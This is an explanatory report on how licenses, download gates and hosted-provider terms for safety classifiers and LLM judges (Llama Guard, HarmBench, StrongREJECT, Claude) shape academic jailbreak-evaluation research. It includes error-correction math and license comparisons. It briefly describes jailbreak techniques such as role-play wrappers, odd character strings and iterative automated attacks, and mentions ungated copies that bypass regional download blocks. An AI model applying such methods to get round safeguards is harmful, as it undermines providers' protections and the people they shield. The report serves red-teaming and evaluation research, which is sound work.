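# How licenses and access terms for safety classifiers shape academic alignment research

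## What are safety classifiers and judges, and why do researchers depend on them?

A safety classifier is an automated system that labels text as harmful or harmless. The text is usually a prompt sent to an AI language model or the model's response. Companies use safety classifiers to filter the traffic of their products. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, use them to decide which responses in a study count as harmful, since a study may produce thousands. Many studies instead use a judge, which is a general-purpose language model that grades another model's responses by written instructions. A study's evaluator is whatever assigns the labels, whether a classifier, a judge or a combination.

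Most evaluators come with conditions. Some developers let anyone download a classifier but attach a license, which sets out how people may use, change and redistribute it. Others ask for a name and an affiliation first, charge for each use, or keep the tool to themselves. Access terms also include regional limits and the terms of service for hosted models, which form the contract between a provider and its users. These terms affect which evaluator a university group uses, and therefore the results it publishes.

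### From prompt to percentage

Much of this research tests whether a model withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out a standard procedure for such tests in three steps. The study starts from a list of harmful behaviors, for example writing a program that secretly records keystrokes. In the first step an attack method turns each behavior into test cases, perhaps by wrapping the request in a role-play or adding a string of odd characters. In the second, the model under test answers every test case. In the third, a classifier reads each answer next to the description of the original behavior and returns 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. The average of those verdicts is the attack success rate:

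ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(rᵢ, y)

Here rᵢ is the response to the i-th of N test cases, y is the behavior and c is the classifier's verdict. If the classifier gives 130 of 520 responses a 1, the reported attack success rate is 25%.

The evaluator is used only in the last step, but the published attack success rate is calculated entirely from its verdicts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish this judge from the criterion researchers care about, which they picture as an expert ruling on whether a response breaks a stated policy. The judge stands in for that expert, so the attack success rate is only a proxy for what readers want to know.

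People could do the labeling, and in small studies they do, but it is expensive. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) hired five labelers to grade each response until a $2,500 budget ran out. This paid for 1,361 labeled responses, at a little under two dollars each. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI hosts, the researchers could run and grade a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their prompts in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar.

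*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For labeling, 39 of the papers used named classifiers, 35 used judges, 14 searched for refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. Researchers also rely on evaluators to define harm. Eighteen of the papers left the definition to the evaluator and another 23 gave none, so the evaluator's developer had in effect decided what "harmful" meant.

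### Guard models, benchmark classifiers and judges

The earliest automated method for judging jailbreaks needs no model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early jailbreak studies counted an attack as a success if the response did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. Anyone can repeat that check exactly, at almost no cost, but it also counts rambling and useless answers as successes. Other researchers used moderation services, hosted classifiers that companies had built to police online content. These detect harmful content but do not check whether the response fulfilled the request. Mu points out that a response can contain toxic language without answering the question, and that a harmful answer can be neutral in tone.

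Moderation services had further drawbacks for people building chatbots. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that each service enforced one fixed policy, that outsiders could not retrain it, and that none distinguished what a user says from what an AI system says. At Meta, they instead built a guard model, which is a language model trained to label prompts or responses against a list of hazards. They built it from Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 family, using 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's red team had labeled.

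Llama Guard's input has four parts: the numbered hazard categories with their descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user or the AI system, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories. Because the hazard list is part of the input, a user can replace it without retraining the model, although the model was trained on Meta's six categories. Inan and colleagues released the weights, the files of learned numbers that make up the model, partly so that others would not depend on "paid APIs with limited bandwidth". Llama Guard was the most common classifier in the review by Wan and colleagues.

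A guard model classifies content as hazardous or not, while a dedicated benchmark classifier has the narrower task of judging whether a response carried out a particular request. Mazeika and colleagues trained theirs from Llama 2 13B, and its input is a description of the requested behavior together with the response. To measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill, they count a clear attempt as a success even if the result is faulty. For example, a keystroke recorder with broken code still scores 1.

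Judges answer whatever question the researcher writes down. The instructions can be a single line asking for a harm rating from 1 to 5, or a page of rules. Souly and colleagues ask their judge whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was, each on a five-point scale that they convert to a range from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal therefore scores 0. A response rated 4 out of 5 for specificity and 3 out of 5 for persuasiveness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. To turn these scores into an attack success rate, researchers must choose a cutoff. A vague sketch of a keystroke recorder would score low under this rubric, though it could count as a full success under the HarmBench rule. A guard model might flag or pass it, depending on whether its hazard list covers computer crime.

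Researchers also combine the types. Souly and colleagues used their hosted judge to grade about 15,000 responses, then trained Gemma 2B, a small downloadable model from Google, to reproduce the grades. The trained model runs on a single graphics processor and needs no hosted service, but its grading standards come from the hosted judge.

### Four ways to get an evaluator

The simplest way to access a classifier is to download its open weights and run them on a local graphics processor, as researchers do with the HarmBench classifier. Souly and colleagues list reproducible results and a view of the model's inner workings as advantages, and extra setup as a drawback.

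Researchers must request access to gated model weights. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, a developer can gate a model by turning on access requests. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes two settings. Under automatic approval, anyone who agrees to share their contact details gets access immediately. Under manual review, the developer decides on each request. Meta asks applicants for its Llama models to fill in their information and accept the license, and Meta's *Getting the models* says the review "could take up to a few days".

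A paid hosted service keeps the weights on the provider's servers. The researcher sends text there and gets back a label or a grade. This requires no graphics processor, which suits a small group, but the provider controls the model. Mazeika and colleagues call closed classifiers "far from ideal" for evaluation because they can change without warning and may be gone within a year. In an informal survey by Souly and colleagues, researchers split evenly between those who preferred hosted evaluators and those who preferred to use their own hardware.

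Some evaluators are private. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, built a set of judges for its jailbreak benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring rules, the stages of the process and the error rates, but withholds the component models and their prompts to keep developers from tuning systems to score well with the judges instead of meeting the standard. Only authorized reviewers can inspect the configuration, so everyone else has to work from the published description.

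A gate controls who receives a model, while a license controls what they may do with it afterwards. Gates and restrictive licenses are easy to confuse because users often meet both on the same web page. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), has a gate but a permissive license. AI2's *Model Card for WildGuard* lists the license as Apache 2.0, an open-source license that allows commercial use and redistribution. But to download the model, users must give their name, affiliation, country, email address and intended use, and tick a box promising to use it for research, after which approval is automatic.

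After a model's release, people can also share copies that keep its license but not its access gate. In *Disable "gated access", it is Apache 2*, Hugging Face user kno10 commented on another Apache-licensed model, pointing out that anybody could download it and upload an ungated copy. Ungated copies of Meta's Llama models also circulate, and in the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, one user recommends them to another who is tired of waiting for approval. Researchers who use these copies avoid the wait, but Meta's license still applies.

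### How an evaluator's errors enter the result

Suppose that a share p of all responses is truly harmful. The evaluator catches a share s of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The rate it reports, m, is then

m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relationship in different symbols. It credits the correction method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. The false positive rate f is the share of harmless responses that are flagged. It is easily mistaken for the share of flags that are wrong, which can be much larger.

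Take an invented study with 1,000 responses, of which 5% are harmful, and an evaluator that catches 90% of those.

| | f = 2% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Harmless responses flagged, out of 950 | 19 | 190 |
| Measured rate | 6.4% | 23.5% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 30% | 81% |

The true rate is 5% in both columns. The study reports nearly five times that rate with the worse evaluator, even though both evaluators detect harm equally well. Most of its flags are false alarms because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate on harmless responses produces many flags. Missed harm matters much less here because perfect detection would add only five flags.

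The left-hand column is realistic. When Wan and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's model, on 1,040 responses, it missed 3 of the 48 that a single human annotator had labeled harmful and flagged 20 of the other 992. That makes s about 94% and f about 2%, and the measured rate is 6.3% when the true rate is 4.6%. "True" here means true by that annotator's criterion.

Evaluator errors can make the measured rate too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the point at which the bias changes direction, which in the notation used here is p = f/(f + 1 − s). The measured rate is too high below this point and too low above it. For the two invented evaluators, the crossover is at about 17% and 67%. The same evaluator can therefore overstate harm in a well-defended model and understate it in a badly defended one.

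Anyone who knows s and f can undo the distortion by solving for p:

p = (m − f)/(s − f)

In the right-hand column this gives (0.235 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.05, the correct answer. The formula fails when s equals f, because an evaluator that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often does not distinguish between them. When s is only slightly larger than f, the small denominator magnifies any error in the inputs, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable.

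Rare harm is hard to measure even with a decent evaluator, because researchers have to estimate s and f from a human-labeled sample. If the true f in the example is 20% but the sample suggests 18%, the corrected rate comes out at 7.6% instead of 5%. If the sample suggests 22%, it comes out at 2.2%. Estimating f to within two percentage points takes roughly 1,500 hand-labeled harmless responses, more than the entire human-labeled set that cost Souly and colleagues $2,500.

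Comparisons between models can be more reliable. If s and f are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (s − f), so it shrinks but keeps its direction. But an evaluator may make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's. For that reason, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks down its evaluator's error rates by model and by type of harm, using 600 human-labeled responses.

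The inversion also fails when the error rates were measured on responses unlike those in the study. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues report that their evaluator missed 16.4% of harmful responses, flagged 37.9% of harmless ones, and labeled 18.65% of responses under attack as unsafe. With s = 83.6%, the formula gives (0.1865 − 0.379)/(0.836 − 0.379), or about −42%, which is impossible. An evaluator with that false positive rate would have flagged almost 38% of the responses even if all were harmless.

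The likely explanation is that the error rates do not carry over to the benchmark. Maple and colleagues measured them on 859 responses to 15 prompts from 12 systems, while the benchmark used 264 prompts and eight systems. The smaller set may have held more borderline answers and fewer plain refusals, which are easy to label. Maple and colleagues caution against reading the absolute rates as precise estimates, and they grade systems relative to a reference system instead. To correct the rates properly, researchers would need to measure new error rates by having people label a sample of the benchmark's own responses and running the evaluator on the same sample. Any group with the hardware can do that with a downloadable evaluator, but doing it with this one requires MLCommons's consent.

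## What do the licenses on downloadable guard models permit?

A university group can download any of the widely used guard models and run it as an evaluator for free. The licenses differ mainly in what they require when the group releases something it made with the model, such as a fine-tuned classifier. One license also excludes many users in the European Union. The table compares seven guard models with two evaluators built for benchmarks, the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT scorer. Souly and colleagues trained the StrongREJECT scorer, a small Gemma model, on a hosted judge's grades.

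| Evaluator | License | Gate | Use restrictions | Training other models on its outputs | Regional exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | Llama 3.1 Community License | Yes | Meta's use policy | Allowed; a released model's name must begin with "Llama" | None |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Llama 4 Community License | Yes | Meta's use policy | Same as Llama Guard 3 8B | EU individuals and companies |
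| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma Terms of Use | Yes | Google's use policy | Allowed; a model trained to imitate it inherits the terms | None |
| WildGuard (AI2) | Apache 2.0 | Yes | None in the license; research promise at the gate | No rule | None |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Apache 2.0 | No | None in the license | No rule | None |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | No | None in the license; separate usage policy | No rule | None |
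| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | No | None in the license | No rule | None |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 2 Community License on the base model | No | Meta's use policy for Llama 2 | Restricted by the base model's license | None |
| StrongREJECT scorer | None stated; Gemma Terms of Use on the base model | On the base model | Google's use policy | Same as ShieldGemma | None |

Apache 2.0 covers four of the nine guard models. Redistributed copies must keep the license text and notices, but the license doesn't forbid any uses or set rules about outputs. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae, Kim and colleagues point out that neither the model cards nor the licenses refer to it (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). They also doubt that a use policy has much legal force next to Apache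 2.0. The license grants broad rights without limits on use, lists everything redistributors must do, and does not require recipients to accept anything.

The other five evaluators carry use restrictions that come from Llama or Gemma, Meta's and Google's families of general-purpose models. Such restrictions are less common among downloadable models in general. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licenses, 17.8% had a custom license that includes a use policy, and 3.4% were Gemma models, for which Google publishes a separate policy. The nine well-known evaluators are not a random sample, but restrictions are more common among them because Meta and Google built their guards from their own models, and the HarmBench and StrongREJECT evaluators were also built from Llama 2 and Gemma.

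### What Meta's license requires of a university

Llama Guard was the most common classifier in the review by Wan and colleagues, so Meta's terms affect more published research than other developers' terms do. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) gives anyone who accepts it a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and redistribute the model. It does not distinguish between academic and commercial users. A group that runs Llama Guard 4 on its own machine and publishes the resulting attack success rates has not distributed a model, so the license's attribution rules do not apply.

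Those rules take effect when someone distributes a model. Anyone who shares the model or a fine-tuned version must include a copy of the license and a notice file, and display "Built with Llama" on a related page. If a developer uses the model or its outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" another model and then distributes it, the new model's name must begin with "Llama".

The naming rule may apply to more alignment research than its wording suggests. A group might develop a defense against jailbreaks, train ten versions of a model, and upload the one with the lowest attack success rate according to Llama Guard 4. The group would arguably have used the classifier's results to improve a model, even though none of the model's weights or training text came from Llama Guard. Using the classifier only to measure a finished model does not raise this issue. Meta's *Troubleshooting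 & FAQ* addresses only the clearer case, in which a developer trains a model on synthetic data generated by a Llama model.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, which applies to Llama Guard 3 8B, has the same naming and notice clauses. The earlier licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were stricter. Meta says they restrict using any part of the models, including their responses, to train another AI model. The HarmBench classifier descends from Llama 2, so a group that wanted to use its verdicts to train a classifier that needs less compute would have to ask whether those verdicts count as Llama 2 outputs.

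The license also incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which has no exemption for research. Most of its prohibitions concern crime, weapons and deception, and a researcher who uses Llama Guard to label responses breaks none of them. Two clauses may conflict with safety research. One forbids intentionally circumventing "usage restrictions or other safety measures", and a study that searches for harmful prompts Llama Guard fails to flag comes close to that. Another forbids interacting with third-party models "designed to generate unlawful content", which could describe a model that researchers have fine-tuned to be harmful so that they can study it, with Llama Guard labeling its responses. Meta invites researchers and academic institutions to write in if their use is prohibited or unclear, and it decides case by case.

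Other clauses bind universities and companies alike. Meta's license requires the licensee to indemnify Meta against third-party claims that arise from the licensee's use. Meta can end the license after a breach, and the licensee must then delete the model. California courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. A student can accept the license on behalf of a university only with legal authority to bind it.

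A licensee whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission from Meta, but this affects only very large companies. Noncommercial terms on training data also mainly affect companies, although a university may run into them if it licenses its classifier to a business or starts a company based on it.

### Conditions inherited from base models, data and hosts

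Most safety classifiers start as a general-purpose model from another developer, and that model's license also applies to anything derived from its weights. The classifier's developers can then license their own contribution. The training prompts and labels may have further terms, and a company that hosts the finished model adds its own terms.

The StrongREJECT scorer combines several of these layers. It is an adapter, a small file of changes that users apply to Gemma 2B's weights. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adapter's model card lists no license and that Google's Gemma Terms of Use apply to the base model. The benchmark's data and code have the permissive MIT license, according to *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026). The grades used to train the scorer came from a hosted judge, whose provider has its own contract with users.

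Copyright law normally gives others no general permission to copy a work that has no license. No precedent has settled whether copyright covers model weights, but Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify because copyright requires human authorship. Researchers have used the scorer despite its missing license. Zloczower and colleagues ran it locally, for noncommercial research, on about two million responses, covering 1,000 prompts at each of 2,016 training checkpoints.

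The gap matters more to a group that wants to post the exact scorer with its paper so that others can rerun the study. The group could follow Google's terms for the Gemma weights, but it would have no stated permission to share the adapter. Many models have the same problem. Chae and colleagues found no explicit license on 15% of the 500 they examined.

Datasets can have stricter terms than the models that developers train on them. BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses with safety labels, has a Creative Commons license that allows only noncommercial use. A university can train a research classifier on it, but it is less clear whether the university may then release that classifier under a license that lets companies use it. Chae and colleagues warn that rights holders in the training data may still assert claims when the weights have a permissive license.

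A company that hosts a guard model adds its own terms to the developer's. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* lists three sets of terms for one classifier: NVIDIA's API Trial Terms of Service for the trial service, the NVIDIA Community Model License for use of the model, and Meta's Llama 4 license, which incorporates Meta's use policy. A group that downloads the weights from Meta and runs them locally has only Meta's license and policy to read. Other hosts, like NVIDIA, leave customers to work out how the documents fit together. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* links to each developer's license and makes the customer responsible for complying with it.

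### Does the EU exclusion cover Llama Guard 4?

The Llama 4 use policy ends with a regional exclusion for "any multimodal models included in Llama 4", meaning those that accept images as well as text. Meta does not grant the license's basic rights to use, copy and modify them to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. When Meta first announced it would withhold a multimodal Llama model from the EU, a spokesperson blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*.

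The policy does not name Llama Guard 4, but the exclusion very probably covers it. The model card, reproduced in project-free-llama's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, describes the classifier as "natively multimodal" and as a pruned version of Llama 4 Scout, one of Meta's general-purpose Llama 4 models. NVIDIA also lists the Llama 4 license for it. A researcher could not avoid the exclusion by giving Llama Guard 4 only text, because the exclusion applies to multimodal models whatever input they are given. It does not cover models that cannot process images. When the Hugging Face user ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether an identical clause covered Llama 3.3 70B, Meta replied that the model is text only.

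It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to universities. A public university is not an individual, and few people would call it a company. Elsewhere, the license uses the broader word "entity", for example in the clause that determines which Meta subsidiary a licensee contracts with. This suggests that "company" in the use policy is narrower, and that an EU university could accept the license as an institution.

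Meta's FAQ discusses the exclusion only for companies and individuals, so it does not settle whether EU universities are covered. It allows an EU resident who works for a company outside the EU to use the models for that company's work, because the license extends to the employer. By analogy, the staff of a licensed university could use Llama Guard 4 in their research. But the exclusion applies to a doctoral student in Paris who accepts the license in her own name, because she is an individual domiciled in the EU. The safest course for an EU university is to ask Meta for written permission.

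A download gate may block researchers even if the license allows their use. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reported that the Hugging Face pages for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models carried a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. If Llama Guard 4 has the same block, it affects EU universities as well as companies.

An EU university still has several options:

- It can use Llama Guard 3 8B, a text classifier under the Llama 3.1 license, which has no such exclusion. On English text in Meta's in-house tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 caught four percentage points fewer and flagged three points more. In the seven other languages tested, the older model caught two points more.
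- It can send text to a hosted copy of Llama Guard 4. The exclusion exempts end users of a product or service that incorporates a multimodal model, and Meta confirms that companies outside the EU may offer such products to customers inside it. NVIDIA, a US company, lists the deployment geography of its hosted version as "Global". A researcher who sends responses to a bare classifier is probably an end user in this sense, though the policy does not define the term.
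- It can ask a collaborator outside the EU to run the evaluator. A university in Zurich or London is outside the exclusion, which names the EU and not Europe as a whole.
- It can switch to one of the guards under Apache 2.0, none of which has a regional exclusion.

The exclusion has little effect on the quality of the text classifiers available to an EU group. It hinders replication more, because rerunning a study scored with Llama Guard 4 requires that exact model. Groups that work with images are more affected, because Meta's older image classifier, Llama Guard 3 11B-vision, belongs to the Llama 3.2 family, whose use policy has the same exclusion.

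### Gated models under open licenses

Some developers use a download gate to add conditions that the license lacks. Apertus 1.5, a family of general-purpose models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS, has an Apache 2.0 license, but users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading the weights. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gate records that agreement and lets the developers send updates to people who deploy the models. AI2 similarly requires people who download WildGuard to promise to use it for research.

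This arrangement is weakest when someone redistributes the model. A person who downloads an ungated copy receives it under Apache 2.0 and may never see the policy or agree to it. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have generally been skeptical of terms that users could reach only through a link. The developers would therefore have difficulty holding that person to the policy. Xu and colleagues do not claim that their arrangement is legally sufficient.

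Meta's use policy is part of its license, which takes effect when someone uses or distributes the model, whether or not they clicked "I Accept". The license therefore also covers ungated copies of Llama Guard. The account project-free-llama hosts a full copy of Llama Guard 4 on a page that shows no access form, and tengsnake's *Llama Guard 4 12B NVFP4* is a compressed version that needs less memory. Such copies get around any regional block, but they do not give an excluded EU user permission to run the model.

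### The cost of training without restricted data

License limits can also affect the quality of a classifier, because developers who want to let companies use their model may have to leave out noncommercial training data. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, measured that cost. Their aim was to build classifiers small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor. They collected 24 public datasets and sorted them by license:

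- Fifteen datasets, with 75,112 prompts, allow commercial use.
- Four datasets, with 22,332 prompts, have noncommercial or copyleft terms. Copyleft licenses require derived works to keep the same license. BeaverTails is in this group.
- Five datasets served only for testing.

The researchers used Llama Guard 3 8B to label each training prompt as safe or as one of seven categories of harm, then trained a range of smaller models to reproduce those labels. The largest, with half a billion parameters, caught 70.8% of the harmful test prompts, compared with 73.6% for Llama Guard 3. The smaller model wrongly flagged 3.8% of 600 harmless prompts and Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

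To isolate the effect of the licenses, da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained one small network twice with the same settings, once on the commercially usable prompts alone and once with the restricted prompts added. Their main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases caught. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the seven categories' F1 scores. The "headline" test set has 1,176 harmful prompts from a public benchmark by MLCommons.

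| | Commercially usable data | Restricted data added |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts after cleaning | 75,022 | 97,354 |
| Macro-F1, headline set | 0.422 | 0.427 |
| Macro-F1, adversarial set | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| False positive rate, harmless prompts | 0.167 | 0.193 |
| F1, self-harm | 0.573 | 0.645 |
| Share of harmful prompts caught | 0.487 | 0.500 |

The extra 22,332 prompts hardly changed the macro-F1 scores, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the license boundary is "a nearly free constraint". With the extra prompts, the network flagged about 16 more of the 600 harmless prompts, but it got better at recognizing self-harm, the harm category with the fewest training examples.

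The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Each column comes from a single training run of the least computationally demanding neural network in the study, which has about 4 million parameters. In the study's main comparison, the same type of network scored 0.451 on the headline set, at least 0.024 above both scores in the table. That gap is about five times the difference that the restricted data made. The gain on self-harm looks larger, but that score rose by 0.049 when the researchers switched off an unrelated correction to the labels. They report only the direction of these effects and do not rely on their size.

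A university that wants a classifier only for its own research can train on all 97,354 prompts and avoid even this small drawback. If it releases the classifier, the Llama 3.1 license requires the classifier's name to begin with "Llama", because the labels came from Llama Guard 3. This applies even if every prompt came from a commercially usable dataset.

The experiment measures what a group loses when license limits constrain how it builds a classifier, not which evaluator it chooses. A group that replaces Llama Guard 4 with another developer's guard changes the model, the training data and the hazard list at once. Varying the training data of one small network cannot show how much that group's attack success rates would change.

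## What do providers' terms allow when a hosted model is the judge, and how are they enforced?

The provider of a hosted judge can monitor the text researchers send, block a request, change the model or close the account. Meta can do none of that when researchers run Llama Guard on a university's own machine. The hosted provider's terms therefore matter throughout the study, and again when someone tries to repeat it.

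Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets researchers grade most harmful text but requires permission to train another model on the grades:

| Use of Claude | Permission needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grading stored responses | Usually not | The content rules prohibit producing or promoting harm, not assessing it |
| Training a small classifier on the grades | Yes | Anthropic prohibits training AI models on outputs without prior authorization |
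| Publishing that classifier | Yes | Publication relies on the permission to train, which should cover release |

OpenAI and Google write their own terms, so a group cannot assume the same answers for their models.

### Three uses of a judge under Anthropic's terms

A university that uses Claude through the API, which lets researchers' own programs send requests, has to follow a commercial contract and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Under an archived version of the contract, only people with legal authority to bind an organization can accept it on the organization's behalf, so a student usually cannot sign for a university. The *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs, including customers who reach Claude through another cloud company. Its current version took effect on November 12, 2026, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications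 of existing rules.

Suppose a group asks Claude which of 5,000 stored responses from a downloadable model are harmful, and some contain malware or instructions for making a weapon. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to create malware, design weapons or promote self-harm. Read literally, these prohibitions do not cover labeling existing text. The policy makes exceptions for authorized security research and, in its section on surveillance, for content moderation, but it has no general exemption for academic research and does not mention grading.

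How the group obtained the responses can matter more than how it grades them. Anyone who jailbreaks Claude needs Anthropic's prior authorization, whichever evaluator scores the results. Anthropic also prohibits using Claude to circumvent the guardrails of other companies' services. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an online essay, explains that many automated jailbreak methods query a model repeatedly and use each outcome to improve the next attempt. If Claude supplies those outcomes during an attack on another company's hosted model, it is arguably helping with the attack, a problem that grading a finished set of responses avoids.

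Anthropic reports any sexual material involving minors that it detects to the authorities, including AI-generated material, and its policy makes no exception for research. A group whose stored responses might include such material should remove any that do before sending the rest to a judge.

Anthropic also limits where people may use Claude, and a customer may not give access to someone in an unsupported region, so a researcher there could not use a coauthor's account. It is less clear whether the coauthor could run the judge and send back only the grades. By contrast, a colleague outside the EU can run Llama Guard 4.

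In the second case, the group uses Claude's grades to train a small classifier that it can run for free. The Usage Policy prohibits using outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorization. Grades are outputs and a safety classifier is an AI model, so the group needs authorization even if the classifier is small and noncommercial.

The commercial contract has a narrower rule. According to ConductAtlas, a website that records clauses from companies' terms, the contract prohibits customers from training "competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval. Customers would still need permission to train a classifier that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless", even though it hardly competes with Claude, because the Usage Policy also applies to them and its rule is not limited to competing models.

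Students who grade responses with a personal Claude subscription are instead bound by Anthropic's consumer terms, which prohibit developing products that compete with Anthropic's own, "including to develop or train" any AI or machine learning model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls this clause "absurdly broad" because it could cover any AI research. On a narrower reading, the words after "including" only give examples of competing products. The Usage Policy's ban on training applies under either reading.

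If a group trains a model to produce responses that Claude rates as harmless, the ban very probably applies, because Claude's grades directly shape the model's weights. It is less clear whether the ban covers using the grades only to choose the best of several trained models, and Meta's naming rule is unclear on the same point.

The method in the second case is a standard way to get a cheap evaluator. Souly and colleagues used it to train the StrongREJECT scorer on grades from a model hosted by OpenAI. A group that wanted to do the same with Claude would need Anthropic's permission first, unless it took labels from a downloadable guard model instead, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues did with Llama Guard 3.

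In the third case, the group publishes its classifier. The Usage Policy has no separate rule for this, so whether the group may publish depends on its permission to train. A group that trained without permission has already broken the policy, and publication makes the violation easy to find. A group that asks for permission should make sure it covers releasing the weights and the graded responses, and allows companies to use them. Otherwise the group may be able to use its classifier but not share it, and nobody else could rerun the study with the same evaluator.

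Anthropic's commercial contract also prohibits helping a third party do anything the same clause restricts. Someone might train a competing model on Claude's published grades, although "harmful" and "harmless" labels would contribute little to a general-purpose chatbot. Downloading the classifier probably doesn't count as accepting Anthropic's terms, whereas Meta's license stays with every copy of a Llama model.

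Publishing an attack success rate that Claude helped to calculate raises none of these problems.

### How OpenAI's and Google's terms compare

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five providers as they stood in November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, and looked for counterparts in the other four. They then sorted the clauses into 15 categories. Anthropic had clauses in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. These are the categories that bear most on a study of harmful text:

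| Prohibited use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compromising computer systems | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Developing weapons | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Harmful content, such as bullying or promoting suicide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sexually explicit content | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
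| Abuse of the provider's platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A dash means that Davidson and colleagues found no specific clause, though a broader one may still prohibit the use. Google, for instance, had no category for weapons but prohibited illegal activities, which usually include building a bomb.

All five providers prohibited abuse of their platforms, which often included bypassing a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would forbid independent research into how easily users can breach those guardrails, and they propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to permit it. Their conclusion is about attacks on a provider's model, and it doesn't imply that the terms forbid using that model to grade stored responses from another one.

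Anthropic lists its ban on training among its rules against platform abuse, but the 15 categories do not show which other providers prohibit training on outputs. A group that wants to train a classifier on grades from OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini has to check the exact clause. The wording matters because a ban on training "competing" models, as in one of Anthropic's two documents, leaves room for a small safety classifier, while the other document's ban on training any model does not.

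OpenAI required its review and approval for any use of its models for "national security or intelligence purposes". Davidson and colleagues found no link to a procedure for getting that approval, and they expect the clause to rule out OpenAI's models for many projects with military or security funding. A university group using a defense agency's grant to grade responses about terrorism would have reason to choose another judge. OpenAI also prohibited evaluating or classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits. A study that scored real users' messages and then rated the users as dangerous might violate that rule, but labeling a chatbot's responses does not.

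Google's terms were less detailed, and Davidson and colleagues describe them as "broad, vague, and light touch". They were also harder to find. A researcher using Gemini through the API had to consult the Gemini API terms, Google's general API terms and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Vague rules leave the provider more room to decide later what they cover, so having fewer specific prohibitions does not necessarily make Google's models safer for researchers to use as judges.

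Davidson and colleagues compared the providers' documents but not their enforcement, and did not interview any researchers affected by the terms. Providers revise their terms often, and Anthropic has replaced its Usage Policy since the comparison.

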